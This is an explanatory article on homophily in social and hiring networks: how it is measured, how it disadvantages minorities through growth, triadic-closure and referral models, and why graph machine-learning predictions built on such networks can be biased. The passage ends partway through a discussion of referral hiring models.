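# Homophily in social and hiring networks as a source of biased predictions in machine learning on graphs

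## What homophily is and how machines predict from networks

Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others who share a characteristic, such as ethnicity, age, religion or gender. It appears in marriages, friendships and working relationships, and therefore in the records that online platforms, recruiters and lenders keep of who knows whom. Machine learning systems trained on these records suggest new contacts, rank people in search results, and infer facts about a person from their friends. When most ties run inside groups, these systems can serve one group, often the smaller one, worse than another. Other possible causes of this disparity are differences between groups in size, in how many ties their members have, and in how much the records contain about them. Much of the research tries to determine which of these factors, including homophily, is responsible.

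### Graphs and prediction

A graph represents a network mathematically as a set of nodes and links, where each link joins two nodes. In a friendship network, the nodes are people and the links are friendships. In *Birds of a Feather*, the standard review of sociological work on homophily, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) count any person, organisation or other entity that can have ties as a node. Some links have a direction, as when one user follows another who does not follow back. The definitions below assume mutual links, which are simpler.

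A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, ethnicity or age, that divides people into the groups being compared. A same-group link connects two people with the same value of the attribute, and a cross-group link connects two people with different values. "Majority" and "minority" refer only to the number of people in each group. In an engineering firm with 80 men and 20 women, women are the minority, regardless of the gender balance in the surrounding city.

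Link prediction means estimating which pairs of people are, or should be, linked, as in the "people you may know" list on a social platform. Node classification means predicting a label for one person, such as whether a loan applicant will repay, from that person's data and ties. Both tasks can use homophily directly. *The Homophily Principle in Social Network Analysis* (Khanam, Srivastava and Mago, 2020) describes using it to estimate the probability that two users will connect, and to guess a Twitter user's occupation from the accounts the user follows and those that follow back. If accountants tend to know accountants, a person's contacts are evidence about that person's job.

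A model needs the network in numerical form to do either task. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a person's position in the network, learned so that linked people get similar lists. Suppose two colleagues with many common contacts have the embeddings (0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2), while a stranger in another city has (−0.6, 0.9). A common method scores a pair by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The colleagues score 0.58, and the first colleague and the stranger score −0.39, so the system would suggest the colleagues to each other but would not suggest the stranger to the first colleague.

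A graph neural network computes each person's embedding by repeatedly combining that person's data with data from their neighbours, the people they are linked to. For a loan applicant, the first round mixes the applicant's income and payment history with an average of the same figures for the applicant's contacts, using weights the model learned in training. The second round repeats the mixing with the updated figures, which brings in information from the contacts' own contacts. Two applicants with identical finances can get different predictions because they know different people.

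### The history of the term

People noticed that friends tend to be alike long before the pattern had a name. McPherson and colleagues find the idea in Aristotle and Plato, though they acknowledge in a footnote that both also thought opposites might attract. In the 1920s and 1930s, researchers who watched schoolchildren noted that friendships and play groups formed more often among children of similar background. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton introduced the term "homophily" in print in 1954, in an essay on friendship in two American housing projects. The essay defined homophily as a tendency for friendships to form "between those who are alike in some designated ..." (quoted in Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, *Homophily*, 2019). Lazarsfeld and Merton called the opposite tendency heterophily.

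They also distinguished status homophily, which concerns characteristics such as race, sex, age, religion or occupation, from value homophily, which concerns attitudes and beliefs. Research on biased predictions deals almost entirely with status homophily because it compares groups defined by gender, ethnicity or age. The 1954 evidence, however, was mostly about values. It came from a survey of Addison Terrace, a public housing project in Pittsburgh with roughly equal numbers of Black and white residents. The researchers asked residents to name their three closest friends, and grouped them by whether they thought Black and white people should live together in housing projects and whether they thought the two groups got along. According to Kurgan and colleagues, 34% of the white residents held the most favourable views on both questions, and 45% of these residents' friendships were with others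 who shared those views. Among the 21% with the most hostile views, 24% of friendships were with others of the same opinion, barely more than expected by chance.

Lazarsfeld and Merton left the Black residents' answers out of this analysis. Black residents were about 51% of the respondents, and 88% of them gave the favourable answers, which the researchers thought left too few dissenters for a comparison. Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan, who went through Merton's archive, emphasise this omission in *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks* (2021). They argue that later network science took a contingent finding from a segregated housing project and treated it as a law of nature, one that presents segregation as the result of people's affection for their own kind. The management of Addison Terrace had in fact housed Black and white families in separate buildings, except in one,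 where it separated them by floor.

Their criticism bears on what the pattern means, not on whether it exists, since many later surveys found it with better samples. The 1954 essay was more careful about that meaning than much of the later work. A footnote, which Albrecht and colleagues quote, calls homophily and heterophily "descriptive, not interpretative, concepts". A count of friendships can show that ties form within groups, but not whether people preferred it that way or whether landlords, schools and employers had arranged who would meet whom. The distinction is easy to lose because "homophily" sounds like a preference, and Laber and Klein (2026), in *A Guide to Higher-Order Homophily*, note that researchers have often used the word that way. Laber and Klein use it to describe the interactions themselves, meaning that similar people interact more often than they would by chance.

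In *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots*, the economist Jackson (2024) uses a 1977 study by Verbrugge to show the extent of homophily. Verbrugge asked people about their closest friends and compared the answers across 240 categories of age, schooling, profession, religion, marital status and employment. For each category she computed an odds ratio. For Catholics, this is the odds that a Catholic names a Catholic as closest friend, divided by the odds that a non-Catholic does so, and a value of 1 means no homophily. The ratio for Catholics in Detroit was 6.3. If half of the non-Catholics in a city named a Catholic as their closest friend, a ratio of 6.3 would imply that about 86% of the Catholics did. All 240 odds ratios were above 1, and 225 of them were significantly so, with values between 2.2 and 81.

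Verbrugge's 240 results are not independent, because the categories overlap (religion goes with neighbourhood, and schooling with profession), but none of them pointed the other way. Closest friendships are strong ties, but McPherson and colleagues report similar patterns for relationships ranging from marriage to appearing together in public. They rank race and ethnicity as the strongest divide in the United States, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender in roughly that order. In one national survey they cite, only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named anyone of another race.

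### Measuring homophily

Laber and Klein point out that measuring homophily requires three decisions: what counts as an interaction, what counts as similarity, and what "chance" would look like. For friendships between people of two recorded groups, the first two are fairly clear. Chance is harder to define, as a small invented network shows.

The network has 80 majority members, 20 minority members and 500 links.

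| Kind of pair | Possible pairs | Links | Share of pairs with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority–majority | 3,160 | 405 | 12.8% |
| Minority–minority | 190 | 20 | 10.5% |
| All same-group pairs | 3,350 | 425 | 12.7% |
| Cross-group pairs | 1,600 | 75 | 4.7% |
| All pairs | 4,950 | 500 | 10.1% |

The simplest measure is the share of same-group links, which computer scientists often call edge homophily:

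s = (number of same-group links) ÷ (number of all links)

Here s = 425 ÷ 500 = 85%, but we would expect most of that share even if the links had formed at random. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 3,350 are same-group pairs, because the majority has so many members to pair with one another. Random links would therefore join people of the same group 67.7% of the time on average. McPherson and colleagues call this part baseline homophily and the excess over it inbreeding homophily, a term they use without implying personal choice.

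The raw share of same-group links is more misleading when group sizes are more unequal. In *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) consider two networks of 100 nodes in which every pair has a link with probability one half, regardless of group, so neither network has any homophily. The expected share of same-group links is 0.5 with groups of 50 and 50, but 0.96 with groups of 98 and 2. By this measure, a workforce that is 2% female would look extremely segregated compared with one that is half female, even if gender had played no part in who befriended whom.

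Assortativity corrects for this by subtracting what chance would produce. In 2003 the physicist Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, gave the formula that most later work uses. For two groups and mutual links it reduces to

r = (s − e) ÷ (1 − e), where e = a₁² + a₂²

Here a₁ and a₂ are the shares of all link-ends that belong to each group. The example's 500 links have 1,000 ends, of which the majority holds 2 × 405 + 75 = 885 and the minority 2 × 20 + 75 = 115. If every link were cut in half and the loose ends rejoined at random, both ends of a link would belong to the majority with probability 0.885², or 78.3%, and both to the minority with probability 0.115², or 1.3%, which gives e = 79.6%. Assortativity is then (0.850 − 0.796) ÷ (1 − 0.796), or about 0.26. A value of 0 means that ties are as mixed as expected by chance, 1 means that no link crosses between groups, and a negative value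 means that cross-group links are more common than expected by chance. Newman computed 0.621 for race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco, from a 1992 survey, and called that strong.

The baseline of 79.6% is higher than the 67.7% above because Newman's calculation keeps each group's total number of ties fixed, while drawing pairs at random treats every person alike. In the example, majority members have 11.1 ties on average and minority members have 5.75. This difference may not belong in the baseline. If minority members have few ties because of homophily, a baseline that takes those few ties as given already includes part of homophily's effect, so comparing the network with it understates homophily.

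In 1958 the sociologist James Coleman proposed an index whose baseline uses both ties and head counts. It assumes that people keep their number of ties but pick partners at random from the whole population, so a group's share of ties determines how often its members are at one end of a link, and its share of the population determines how often they are at the other. Eminente, Omodei and Starnini (2026), in *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks*, tested this baseline on a model network with a 20% minority and homophily set to 0.60. Coleman's index returned 0.60, while a baseline from head counts alone returned 0.67 because it counted the majority's extra ties as segregation. Newman's formula gives about 0.44 for the same model.

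Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, had already shown that this shortfall grows as the minority shrinks. In their model, they fixed the tendency to form same-group ties at a high level and varied only the group sizes. Assortativity fell from 0.6 with equal groups towards 0 with a tiny minority. To correct for this, they divide the share of links between each pair of groups by the product of the groups' sizes before applying the formula. On GitHub, a platform where programmers collaborate and where women made up 6% of the network, ordinary assortativity by gender was 0.04 and the adjusted figure was about 0.15. Among computer scientists who wrote papers together, the ordinary measure rose between 1980 and 2010 while the adjusted one stayed near 0.15. The change was mainly in the minority's share, which rose from 11%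 to 21%.

Applied to the 100-person network, the rival measures give quite different pictures of the same 500 links:

| Measure | Same-group share expected by chance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of same-group links | none | 0.85 |
| Excess over random pairs | 67.7% | 0.54 |
| Coleman's index | 73.1% | 0.44 |
| Adjusted assortativity | adjusts for group size instead | 0.41 |
| Assortativity | 79.6% | 0.26 |

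Any single measure of homophily also hides differences in how strongly each group keeps to itself. Karimi and Oliveira construct a case in which the minority strongly favours its own members and the majority strongly favours outsiders, yet both the ordinary and the adjusted measure are exactly zero. The asymmetry in the example network is milder. Minority members have on average 3.75 ties to the majority and 2 to the minority, so most of their ties are to the majority, while majority members have on average fewer than one tie to the minority.

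A measure of homophily based on one attribute also cannot show which attribute caused the pattern. Eminente and colleagues simulate a school of 60 students who favour friends of their own gender and are indifferent to race. Most of the Black students are girls and most of the white students are boys, so only 23% of friendships are between Black and white students, compared with 49% expected by chance. An analyst with data only on race would correctly report strong racial homophily, but might wrongly infer that the students prefer friends of their own race.

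There is no single agreed measure of homophily. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, list sixteen for ties between pairs of people, several of them with known defects. Which of two networks counts as more homophilous can depend on the measure. When Mironov and Prokhorenkova compared 1,000 pairs of graphs, the raw share and assortativity gave the same answer for only 73% of the pairs. The graphs were molecules, with atoms in place of people, so the percentage may differ for social networks, but the formulas allow the same kind of reversal there. Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose a measure that meets all the conditions they set for mutual links. Assortativity fails one of these, that removing a cross-group link should never make a network look less homophilous. They also prove that no measure can meet all their conditions when links have a direction, as follows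 do on a social platform. On the example, their proposed measure gives 0.41, the same to two decimals as Karimi and Oliveira's adjustment.

Assortativity is still widely used, and it works reasonably well for tracking one network over time if its group sizes stay the same. It is less reliable for comparing networks with different group sizes, such as one with a 6% minority and one with a 40% minority.

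### Three gaps between groups

Measures of homophily describe a network. To describe what a model does with it, researchers commonly make three comparisons of prediction rates.

In link prediction, the dyadic parity gap is the difference between the predicted link rates of same-group and cross-group pairs ("dyad" is sociologists' word for a pair). In the example, links exist for 12.7% of same-group pairs and 4.7% of cross-group pairs, so a model that reproduced the network exactly would have a gap of 8 points. If another model also predicts 500 links but places 470 within groups and 30 across them, its rates are 14.0% and 1.9%, and the gap grows to about 12 points. This is an example of amplification, in which a prediction is more segregated or more unequal than the data the model learned from.

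A model with a gap of zero, predicting 500 links at an equal rate for all pairs, would put about 338 inside groups and 162 across them. Only 75 cross-group links exist, so at least 87 of its predictions would be wrong as descriptions of the network. Whether they would also be wrong as recommendations depends on the platform's purpose. A platform meant to help new users find the friends they already have has reason to copy the existing pattern, but one meant to introduce people who would never otherwise meet does not.

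For predictions about individuals, the group parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a favourable prediction. If a lender's model approves 48 of the 80 majority members and 8 of the 20 minority members, the rates are 60% and 40% and the gap is 20 percentage points. Papers use "demographic parity" or "statistical parity" both for this comparison between people and for the one between pairs, which can be confusing because either gap can change without the other. A model could recommend cross-group links as often as same-group links and still, in a separate task, refuse loans to most of the minority.

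Unlike these two gaps, the equal opportunity gap accounts for who merits the prediction. It is the same kind of difference, but counted only among people who merit the favourable label or pairs that truly have a link. If 50 majority members and 10 minority members would repay, and the lender's model approves 45 of the 50 and 8 of the 10, the approval rates are 90% and 80%. The equal opportunity gap is then 10 points, half the group parity gap. The other 10 points come partly from the difference between the groups' repayment rates in this example and partly from the model approving three majority members who would default. The calculation assumes that the repayment record is a fair measure of merit, which is doubtful if past lenders treated the groups differently.

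For link prediction, researchers usually estimate the equal opportunity gap by hiding some known links, training the model on the rest and checking how many hidden links it recovers. Hiding a fifth of the example's links at random would remove, on average, 85 same-group and 15 cross-group links. A model that recovered 68 of the 85 and 9 of the 15 would have recovery rates of 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 points. With only 15 cross-group links to test on, however, recovering one more or one fewer of them would change the gap by nearly 7 points.

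## How ties between similar people leave few links between groups

The 100-person example network has fewer than half as many cross-group links as random linking would produce. This can happen because members of the two groups rarely meet, or because they meet but prefer their own group. The two causes need different remedies but look much the same in a dataset.

### Exposure and choice

Jackson divides homophily into exposure, which is whom people meet, and choice, which is whom they favor among those they meet. Schools group children by age and sometimes by earlier achievement, and housing prices sort families by income. Since people mostly befriend those around them, this sorting produces homophily even among people who have no preference for similar friends. Choice adds to it when people in a mixed group befriend those with a similar background. The two are hard to separate because people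 partly choose their surroundings. A student at a university full of people like herself may have picked it for that reason, or may have had no other offer.

Sociologists also distinguish induced homophily, which would arise even if people chose contacts at random within their classes, workplaces and friendship circles, from choice homophily, which is anything beyond that. Suppose a town has a school whose staff is 80% women and a bank of the same size whose staff is 80% men. If everyone befriends colleagues at random, 68% of friendships will be between people of the same gender, compared with 50% if they chose at random from both staffs combined. All 18 extra points are induced homophily, which McPherson and colleagues' term "inbreeding homophily" also covers.

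To separate the two, researchers need to see ties as they form. In *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, Kossinets and Watts (2009) combined email logs with personal and course records for 30,396 students and employees of an American university. They counted two people as tied if each had emailed the other in the past 60 days. They scored each pair's similarity from 0 to 6, with one point for each match in gender, age, status (such as undergraduate or professor), field, years at the university, and whether they came from the United States.

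Pairs that matched on all six characteristics were about 50 times as likely to form a tie as pairs that matched on none. Among pairs with a common contact, the ratio was only about 4. Among pairs in the same group, which the researchers inferred from bulk emails both people had received, similarity made no clear difference. About 60% of new ties joined people who already had a common contact, and about 30% joined members of the same group, with some overlap.

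Preference may still matter, because people may join groups to meet others like themselves. Kossinets and Watts found that, among pairs who shared no group in the autumn, the most similar were about 300 times as likely as the least similar to share one in the spring. Some of this difference is nearly automatic, since field and year of study largely determine which classes a student takes. The data also did not include race or economic status, where preferences might be stronger. Still, the study establishes that similarity has most of its effect before two people are in a position to meet, through the groups and friends they already have.

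Most datasets record a network at a single moment, without this history. Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2024), in *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities*, estimate preferences from such a snapshot. They count the ways to join the two groups' link-ends for each possible number of cross-group links, then find the strength of preference that makes the observed number most likely. This method corrects for differences in group size and in how many ties each group has, and it recovered the right values from simulated networks. But it cannot correct for separate schools or workplaces, because these reduce cross-group links just as a preference would. Its estimate of choice homophily therefore still includes some effect of exposure.

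### How a minority ends up with fewer ties

Homophily affects how many ties people have as well as whom the ties are with. Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, studied this with a model in which a network grows by one person at a time. Each newcomer makes a fixed number of links to people already present. The probability that newcomer j links to person i is

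P(j links to i) = (h_ij × k_i) ÷ (the sum of h_lj × k_l over every person l already present)

Here k_i is the number of ties person i already has. The homophily weight h_ij equals h if i and j belong to the same group and 1 − h if they do not. At h = 0.5 group membership has no effect, at h = 1 people link only within their group, and at h = 0 they link only outside it. Multiplying by k_i adds preferential attachment, the tendency of new ties to go to people who already have many.

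If a minority member joins the example network and h is 0.8, the 115 link-ends held by the 20 existing minority members have a total weight of 0.8 × 115 = 92, and the 885 held by the 80 majority members have a total weight of 0.2 × 885 = 177. A minority member with 6 ties has a 4.8 ÷ 269, or 1.8%, chance of receiving the newcomer's first link, compared with 0.8% for a majority member with 11 ties. But the link still goes to someone in the majority 66% of the time, because that group is much larger and better connected. For a majority newcomer, the total weights are 708 for the majority and 23 for the minority, so the first link goes to a minority member only 3% of the time.

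If this continues for long enough, each group's share of all link-ends settles at a fixed value. Solving Karimi and colleagues' equation for that value gives:

| Homophily (h) | Share of link-ends held by a 10% minority | Share held by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 8.1% | 17.3% |
| 0.8 | 7.0% | 16.2% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% |

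The top rows show the heterophilic case, in which people prefer the other group. At h = 0 every link joins the two groups, so a minority of any size holds half of the link ends. Members of a 20% minority therefore have on average four times as many ties as members of the majority. Under homophily the minority's share of link ends falls below its share of the population, and the smaller minority loses proportionally more. Its share is lowest at around h = 0.8, where majority newcomers almost never link to minority members and many minority newcomers still link to well-connected people in the majority.

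At h = 1 the minority recovers its full share because its newcomers link only to other minority members, but the network has split in two. Equal numbers of ties did not give the two groups equal access to information. When Karimi and colleagues simulated news spreading from person to person, the time it took to cross between groups rose steeply once h passed 0.9.

Preferential attachment widens the gap over time. With a 20% minority and h = 0.8, the model's equations imply that as the network grows a hundredfold, an early majority member's ties multiply by about 11 and an early minority member's by about 6. Minority members are therefore scarcest among the people with the most ties, which matters for algorithms that rank people by their connections.

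Karimi and colleagues compared the model with four real networks, and it reproduced fairly well who had the most ties in each, but the choice of networks limits how much this supports the model. In two of them the minority was over-represented among the best connected, as the model predicts for heterophily. One of these linked sex workers to their clients, so every tie crossed groups by definition. The other came from a Swedish dating site. Lee, Karimi and colleagues (2017), who used the same network, explain in *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks* that they inferred its two groups from the ties, looking for the division that put the most links across it, so some heterophily was guaranteed. The most homophilic network, where the minority was far below its share among the best connected, linked physics papers by citation. The only homophilic network of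 people linked 280,200 computer scientists by joint papers. Women were 22% of them, h was about 0.57, and women's presence among the best connected was only slightly below their share. This agrees with the model, which predicts a modest loss at such mild homophily, but it does not test the large losses predicted at an h of 0.8.

### Friends of friends

Triadic closure is the tendency of two people with a common contact to become connected. If two groups are equal in size and 70% of each person's friends are from their own group, a friend of a friend is from that person's group 58% of the time, because either both steps stay inside the group (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both steps cross (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). People who meet through friends are therefore more likely to be from the same group than people who meet at random (50%), but less likely than existing friends (70%).

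*On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (2022) proves that in a network with homophily, adding a link between friends of friends makes the network more integrated than it was, but less integrated than adding a link at random would. This helps explain why researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether links between friends of friends reduce segregation.

People also choose among the friends of friends they meet, which can make triadic closure a source of segregation. *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018) models this in a fixed population. At each step, a randomly chosen person considers a new contact, who is a friend of a friend with probability c and anyone in the population otherwise. The person accepts a candidate from the same group with probability s and one from the other group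 with probability 1 − s. After accepting, the person drops an old tie at random.

With equal groups, a same-group preference of s = 0.7 and no triadic closure, 70% of ties are within groups. If half of all candidates are friends of friends, the share settles at 75%, because each same-group tie makes the next set of candidates slightly more alike and the preference then applies to that set. When every candidate is a friend of a friend, even a moderate preference eventually separates the groups completely. At high levels of closure, the model can also produce a core and a periphery. Members of the core group link almost exclusively to each other, while members of the other group link mostly to the core, even though they prefer their own group. When the groups are equal, either one can become the core by chance.

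The size of this effect in real networks is uncertain. Asikainen and colleagues fitted the model to several datasets. In a network of political blogs and in the largest of 100 university Facebook networks, they found that the preference needed to explain the observed homophily could be up to about 60% weaker than estimated from the raw figures. This upper limit assumes that all ties form through triadic closure. The fit also assumes that the networks have reached a steady state and that nothing else, such as shared classes, brings similar people together. Another of their results depends less on exact figures. For some parameter values, the final state depends on where the network started, so a population can stay as segregated as before even if its preferences weaken. Efforts to increase mixing would then work better early in a network's life.

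In *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily*, Bachmann, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) combined all three mechanisms in one growth model and did not find this amplification. They simulated networks of 5,000 people with a 20% minority, in which each newcomer makes three links. The first can go to anyone, and each of the other two has a set probability of being limited to friends of friends. Homophily had by far the largest effect on segregation. Triadic closure reduced segregation when newcomers chose at random among friends of friends. When they also favoured their own group among friends of friends, triadic closure had no effect on segregation in homophilic networks.

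The 2026 model may disagree with Asikainen and colleagues because of how ties change. In the 2026 model, people make links only on arrival and keep them permanently, whereas in the earlier one they repeatedly replace ties, which lets a small bias build up. Neither study tests this explanation. Real people drop old ties and make new ones, so the 2026 model probably understates the potential for amplification, although it fits the co-authorships a person accumulates over a career fairly well.

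The 2026 study also separates three kinds of inequality that are easy to confuse:

- Inequality among all individuals comes mainly from preferential attachment. Triadic closure usually adds to it, because someone with many ties is a friend of a friend to many people.
- Inequality between the groups comes mainly from homophily. At h = 0.75 a randomly chosen minority member is likely to have fewer ties than a randomly chosen majority member. Triadic closure narrows this gap if the choice among friends of friends is random. On preferential attachment the article contradicts itself, since the results section reports that it narrows the gap and the discussion that it widens it.
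- Inequality within a group is greater in whichever group has the advantage. Under moderate homophily a few majority members collect most of the majority's extra ties, and the rest gain little.

Bachmann and colleagues fitted the model to collaborations in physics and computer science and to citations in physics, from 1970 onwards. Women had fewer ties than men in every decade, except in citations from the 1990s on. The version that fitted best had moderate gender homophily and a preference for well-connected people, both in the wider search and among friends of friends. In that version, weaker homophily would reduce women's segregation and their disadvantage in ties, but it would increase inequality among women, because those who already had many ties would gain most. The evidence for triadic closure is less reliable in the collaboration data, because a paper with four authors links all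 four to one another, which creates triangles even if none of them met through a shared contact.

### The homophily trap

These models mostly raise homophily in both groups together. In *Stronger together?*, Oliveira, Neuhäuser and Karimi (2024) worked out what happens when only the minority becomes more homophilous, using a simple network without preferential attachment or triadic closure. They found that the effect depends on whether the minority makes up more than 25% of the population. Below that size, stronger homophily among its members widens the gap between the minority's average number of ties and the majority's. They call this the homophily trap.

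The threshold follows from counting possible partners. In their model, each group has its own homophily. The chance of a link between two minority members is the minority's homophily, h₀, and the chance of a link between a minority and a majority member is the average of 1 − h₀ and 1 − h₁, where h₁ is the majority's homophily. In a network of 1,000 people, 200 of them in the minority, raising h₀ by 0.1 gives each minority member 0.1 × 199, or about 20, more ties inside the group. It also lowers the chance of each cross-group tie by 0.05, so each minority member loses 0.05 × 800 = 40 ties with majority members, and each majority member loses 0.05 × 200 = 10 ties with minority members. Each minority member loses a net 20 or so ties because the group is too small to replace the ties lost outside it. The gap between the groups therefore shifts by about 10 ties per person against the minority.

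In general, for a minority of n₀ people in a population of N, the minority's average minus the majority's changes with h₀ at the rate

2n₀ − N/2 − 1

This is zero when n₀ ÷ N = (N + 2) ÷ (4N), which approaches 25% in large networks. The threshold does not depend on the majority's homophily.

A minority that makes up more than 25% of the population can still lose ties. With 300 minority members out of 1,000, the same increase in h₀ makes each of them gain about 30 ties and lose 35, a net loss of 5. The gap moves in their favour only because majority members lose 15. By the model's formulas, increasing h₀ raises the minority's average number of ties only when the group exceeds about a third of the population. Oliveira and colleagues call the 25% threshold universal, but it depends on the assumption that each group's preference counts for half in every cross-group tie. The threshold would be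 different if one side could veto a tie.

The number of ties a person has also doesn't capture everything they get from them. Oliveira and colleagues cite research in which immigrants found economic opportunities through contacts from their own ethnic group, as well as emotional support that was harder to get outside it. Environmental activists took part in more actions when they identified strongly with their group and spent time with it. Jackson adds that people with a shared background face similar problems and can learn from one another, as new parents do. But immigrants who relied on contacts from their own ethnic group for job referrals were sometimes confined to low-wage work. A minority member who gives up 40 distant acquaintances for 20 close allies may be better off if she needs support, but worse off if she needs to hear about job openings.

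### What the data then contain

A model that learns from a homophilic network has few examples of cross-group ties. In Karimi and colleagues' growth model with a 20% minority, 32% of links cross between groups when group membership is irrelevant, and 15% do when h is 0.8. The example network also has 15%, or 75 links among 1,600 possible cross-group pairs. The other 1,525 pairs have no link, which looks the same in the data whether two people met and did not get on or worked in different buildings and never met. A model trained to predict ties can easily treat people who never met as if they had met and not got on.

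Minority members in the example also have about half as many ties as majority members. This matters when a model estimates something about a person by averaging over their contacts, as a graph neural network does. If contacts vary equally in both groups, the sampling error of that average is about 40% larger for a typical minority member, even if the model treats every tie alike.

A person's contacts are a distorted sample of the population. Lee and colleagues measure the distortion by dividing the minority's share of someone's contacts by its share of the population. If a third of the population belongs to the minority but only one of a person's six contacts does, the ratio is 0.5, and the person would underestimate the minority's share by half. In the example network, where the minority is 20% of the population, minority members make up 8.5% of the majority's contacts (a ratio of 0.42)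 and 35% of the minority's own (1.74). People in both groups would therefore overestimate their own group's share if they judged by their contacts.

Lee and colleagues looked for this bias by surveying about 100 people in each of three countries, the United States, Germany and South Korea. They asked about attributes such as smoking, religious belief and giving to charity, and compared people's estimates for their country with national statistics. Respondents whose contacts were mostly like themselves tended to overestimate how common their own attribute was, and the errors were larger for smaller minorities. However, the same respondents described their contacts and estimated the national figures, so someone who assumes that everybody smokes may have overestimated smoking in both. In some cases, respondents also overestimated very small minorities when their contacts should have led them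 to underestimate them. The researchers suggest that random error was the reason, because a guess about a rare attribute can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

Lee and colleagues calculated the distortion directly from six real networks, including GitHub, so it does not depend on anyone's memory. A model with equal homophily for men and women failed to reproduce the bias on GitHub, especially for women, but a model with stronger homophily for women (0.69) than for men (0.54) succeeded. They also tested in simulated networks whether people could correct their estimates by averaging them with their contacts' estimates. This helped under heterophily but brought no significant improvement under homophily, because the contacts had based their estimates on largely the same people.

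## How homophily shapes hiring and professional networks

Employers fill many vacancies through people who already work for them, so employees' networks affect who hears about a job and who gets it. Rubineau and Fernandez (2013), in *Missing Links*, report that personal contacts play a part in recruiting about half of all workers. They also cite a survey of metropolitan employers in which referrals from current employees were the most common way of finding the latest hire. Jackson points out that if an industry finds its candidates through insiders, someone with no friends there is effectively shut out.

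### What employers gain from referrals

Employers learn only so much about a stranger from a CV and an interview. An employee who refers a friend often knows more, and has reason to be careful because a bad referral reflects on the employee too. *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson, 2020) reviews evidence that referred workers tend to be more productive and inventive than other workers, and that they stay longer.

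Part of this advantage may come from having a friend at work. In studies that Rubineau and Fernandez cite, referred workers performed better at first, but when the person who had referred them left, their performance fell and they became almost twice as likely to leave. An employer can favour referrals for reasons unrelated to gender or ethnicity, but the hiring can still be unequal because employees mostly know people like themselves.

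### How homophily divides referrals

Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each, and 90 people in group A and 60 in group B have jobs. Each employed person makes one referral, and 80% of referrals stay within the group. Group A receives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 referrals, and group B receives 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66. If all the referrals go to unemployed people, group A's 10 unemployed members receive an average of 8.4 each, and group B's 40 receive an average of 1.65.

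Homophily explains less of this fivefold difference than one might expect:

| Referrals that stay within the group | Referrals to A | Referrals to B | Per unemployed member of A | Per unemployed member of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no homophily) | 75 | 75 | 7.5 | 1.88 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 84 | 66 | 8.4 | 1.65 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 90 | 60 | 9.0 | 1.50 | 6.0 |

Without homophily, an unemployed member of group A would still get four times as many referrals, because group A has fewer unemployed people to share them. If the referrals instead go to school leavers, with 100 in each group looking for a first job, those in group A get 0.84 referrals each and those in group B get 0.66. Both would get 0.75 without homophily, so homophily accounts for the whole difference in this case.

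### Three models of unequal networks

Economists and computer scientists have modelled how such differences arise and whether they last. Bolte and colleagues start with an employment gap, as in the example. *Seeing Through Color Blindness* (Okafor, 2025) starts with groups that differ only in size. *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2025) starts with unequal opportunities and assumes that nobody prefers their own group.

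| Model | What differs at the start | How ties form | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolte and colleagues | Employment | Employees mostly refer their own group | The employment gap carries over to later generations |
| Okafor | Group size only | Both groups have the same bias towards their own members | The smaller group gets less than its share of referrals, and lower expected pay |
| Dwork and colleagues | Access to opportunities | People connect when both gain more than the contact costs | A large enough gap grows, and recommending cross-group links can narrow it |

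### When past employment gaps persist

In the model of Bolte and colleagues, each retiring employee refers one newcomer from the next generation. The firm learns how productive this newcomer would be and decides whether to make an offer. If it ends up without the newcomer, it can draw one person at random from a pool of everybody still looking for work, without learning that person's productivity first. Firms therefore hire a referred newcomer whose value exceeds a threshold:

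threshold = the larger of the minimum wage and the average value of people in the pool

Here, the example's 150 employees are the retiring generation and its 200 school leavers are the newcomers. Half of the newcomers in each group are assumed to be productive, with a value of 1, and the other half have a value of 0. If referrals are distributed at random within each group, 43% of group A's newcomers and 52% of group B's get no referral. Firms hire the productive half of those who get at least one, about 28 people from group A and 24 from group B.

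The pool then holds about 95 people whom nobody referred and 53 whom a firm has turned down. Their average value is 0.32, compared with 0.5 for all newcomers. Economists call this a lemons effect, after the slang for a bad used car. People without referrals miss a first chance of a job, and then firms value them less because they share a pool with people other firms rejected. Referrals also affect pay, because firms bid against each other for productive newcomers who have more than one. About 21% of group A's newcomers and 14% of group B's have more than one referral.

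Bolte and colleagues prove that a group with higher employment keeps its advantage in jobs and wages in every later period, as long as the pattern of referrals does not favour the other group. The theorem does not determine the size of that advantage. In the example, 97 of the 150 firms hire from the pool, where group membership does not affect hiring, and the next generation has about 76 people employed in group A and 74 in group B, so the gap shrinks from 30 people to fewer than two. They also show that the gap eventually closes if two equally employed groups would receive referrals in proportion to their size, though they note that strong homophily could delay this for many generations.

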